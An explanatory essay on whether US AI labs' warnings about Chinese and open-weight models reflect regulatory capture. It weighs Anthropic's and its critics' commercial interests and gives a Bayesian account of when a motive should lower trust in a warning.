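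The warnings have not stopped customers from adopting Chinese models. In December 2025, the AFP article *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* described their growing popularity among American programmers. Chinese models have since come to handle more than half of OpenRouter's traffic. According to the Atlantic Council, a survey cited by the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies found that nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Some of those models may be American, and use of Chinese ones might have grown even faster without the warnings.

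### The companies' replies on motive

The accusation of regulatory capture predates Kimi K3. In July 2025, a podcast host asked Amodei about the claim, attributed to critics such as Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only Anthropic could build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anthropic pointed out that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

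David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's chief AI adviser, made a similar accusation that October. He wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

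Amodei gave a fuller answer in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models.

This answer works well for small startups but less well for Anthropic's closest competitors, because a rule based on capability would cover a challenger as soon as its model became a serious alternative to Claude. The cost would also be a larger burden for smaller companies. If testing cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its $65 billion in revenue on it, while a challenger with $100 million in revenue would spend 10%. Kahn accepts that large companies find it easier to comply, but doesn't think this rules out competition. He notes that San Francisco still has more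 than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants have to follow many safety rules.

#### Rules that would bind the accusers

Anthropic has supported rules that would burden its own business. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory outside audits of the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*, he wrote that a failing model's release should be "blocked or reversed". Axios reported that Anthropic wanted penalties tied to a company's global revenue, which would make Anthropic's own fines among the largest.

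OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about supporting regulation. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, made companies publish the findings and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. The companies have similar interests, so the difference suggests that Anthropic doesn't choose its positions solely to protect its business.

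Sacks's objections to such rules are hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules protect American companies from China. He argues that regulation would entrench the largest laboratories, and also that it would handicap the United States because Beijing would not adopt the same limits. Both could be true, since American startups might lose ground to Anthropic while Anthropic lost ground to Moonshot. American regulators cannot directly stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights, so a testing rule that bound only American companies would help Chinese competitors unless Washington also kept untested Chinese models out of the American market.

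The risk of capture would be greater if established companies ran the tests themselves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory agency for the industry, according to Just Security. The agency's largest members might set standards that suited their own products. Outside board members and published test methods would reduce that risk.

### What the critics stand to gain

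Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic also have interests, so suspicion of motives applies to both sides.

| Critic | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | The leading closed laboratories want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition" | A technology investor and political ally of the administration |
| Jensen Huang | American companies should not fear "excellent" Chinese models | Nvidia sells the chips that run open models |
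| Yann LeCun | People seeking capture use dubious studies to frighten politicians | Worked for Meta, which published open models, when he said this |
| Clément Delangue | His company, Hugging Face, signed the July letter | Hugging Face hosts open models |
| The Chinese government | American restrictions are unjustified | Its companies would lose customers |

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold large parts of their AI investments, but Gizmodo noted that questions about his position continued. LeCun made his remark in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude. Claude is a closed model, so the report was an odd basis for a campaign against open ones.

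Companies that build on other developers' models want low prices. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, told Fortune that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Forlini concluded that everyone who had commented on the ban had a business interest in preventing it.

The Chinese government has rejected American threats of restrictions, according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) used the July letter to portray Washington as intent on containment against the wishes of its own industry. That portrayal leaves out the American companies that had asked for restrictions.

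Some opponents of a ban have less to gain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Both coalitions include what Yandle called Baptists, who argue on principle, and bootleggers, who stand to profit.

### When a motive should lower trust

Established companies may have a commercial motive for calling open-weight and Chinese developers irresponsible, but that doesn't make the accusation false. The motive matters more when nobody else can check the accusation.

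Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. If a company would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, its warning should raise their estimate to 75%. If its commercial interests would lead it to warn about 80% of harmless models instead of 30%, its warning should raise their estimate only to about 53%.

Amodei's 2025 remark about DeepSeek's bioweapons test deserved skepticism because he gave no scores. Anthropic's claims about particular distillers' accounts also deserve skepticism because the records remain private. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability deserve more trust because American and Japanese government testers reached similar conclusions.

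Such independent results are the main evidence against the claim that the danger is exaggerated. British, Japanese and Chinese testers, as well as CAISI, found problems with Chinese models. Hartford argues that CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was meant to protect American companies' profits, but that doesn't explain the other testers' findings.

The critics are on firmer ground about a ban on Chinese models, which even Amodei says would shield American companies without stopping criminals.
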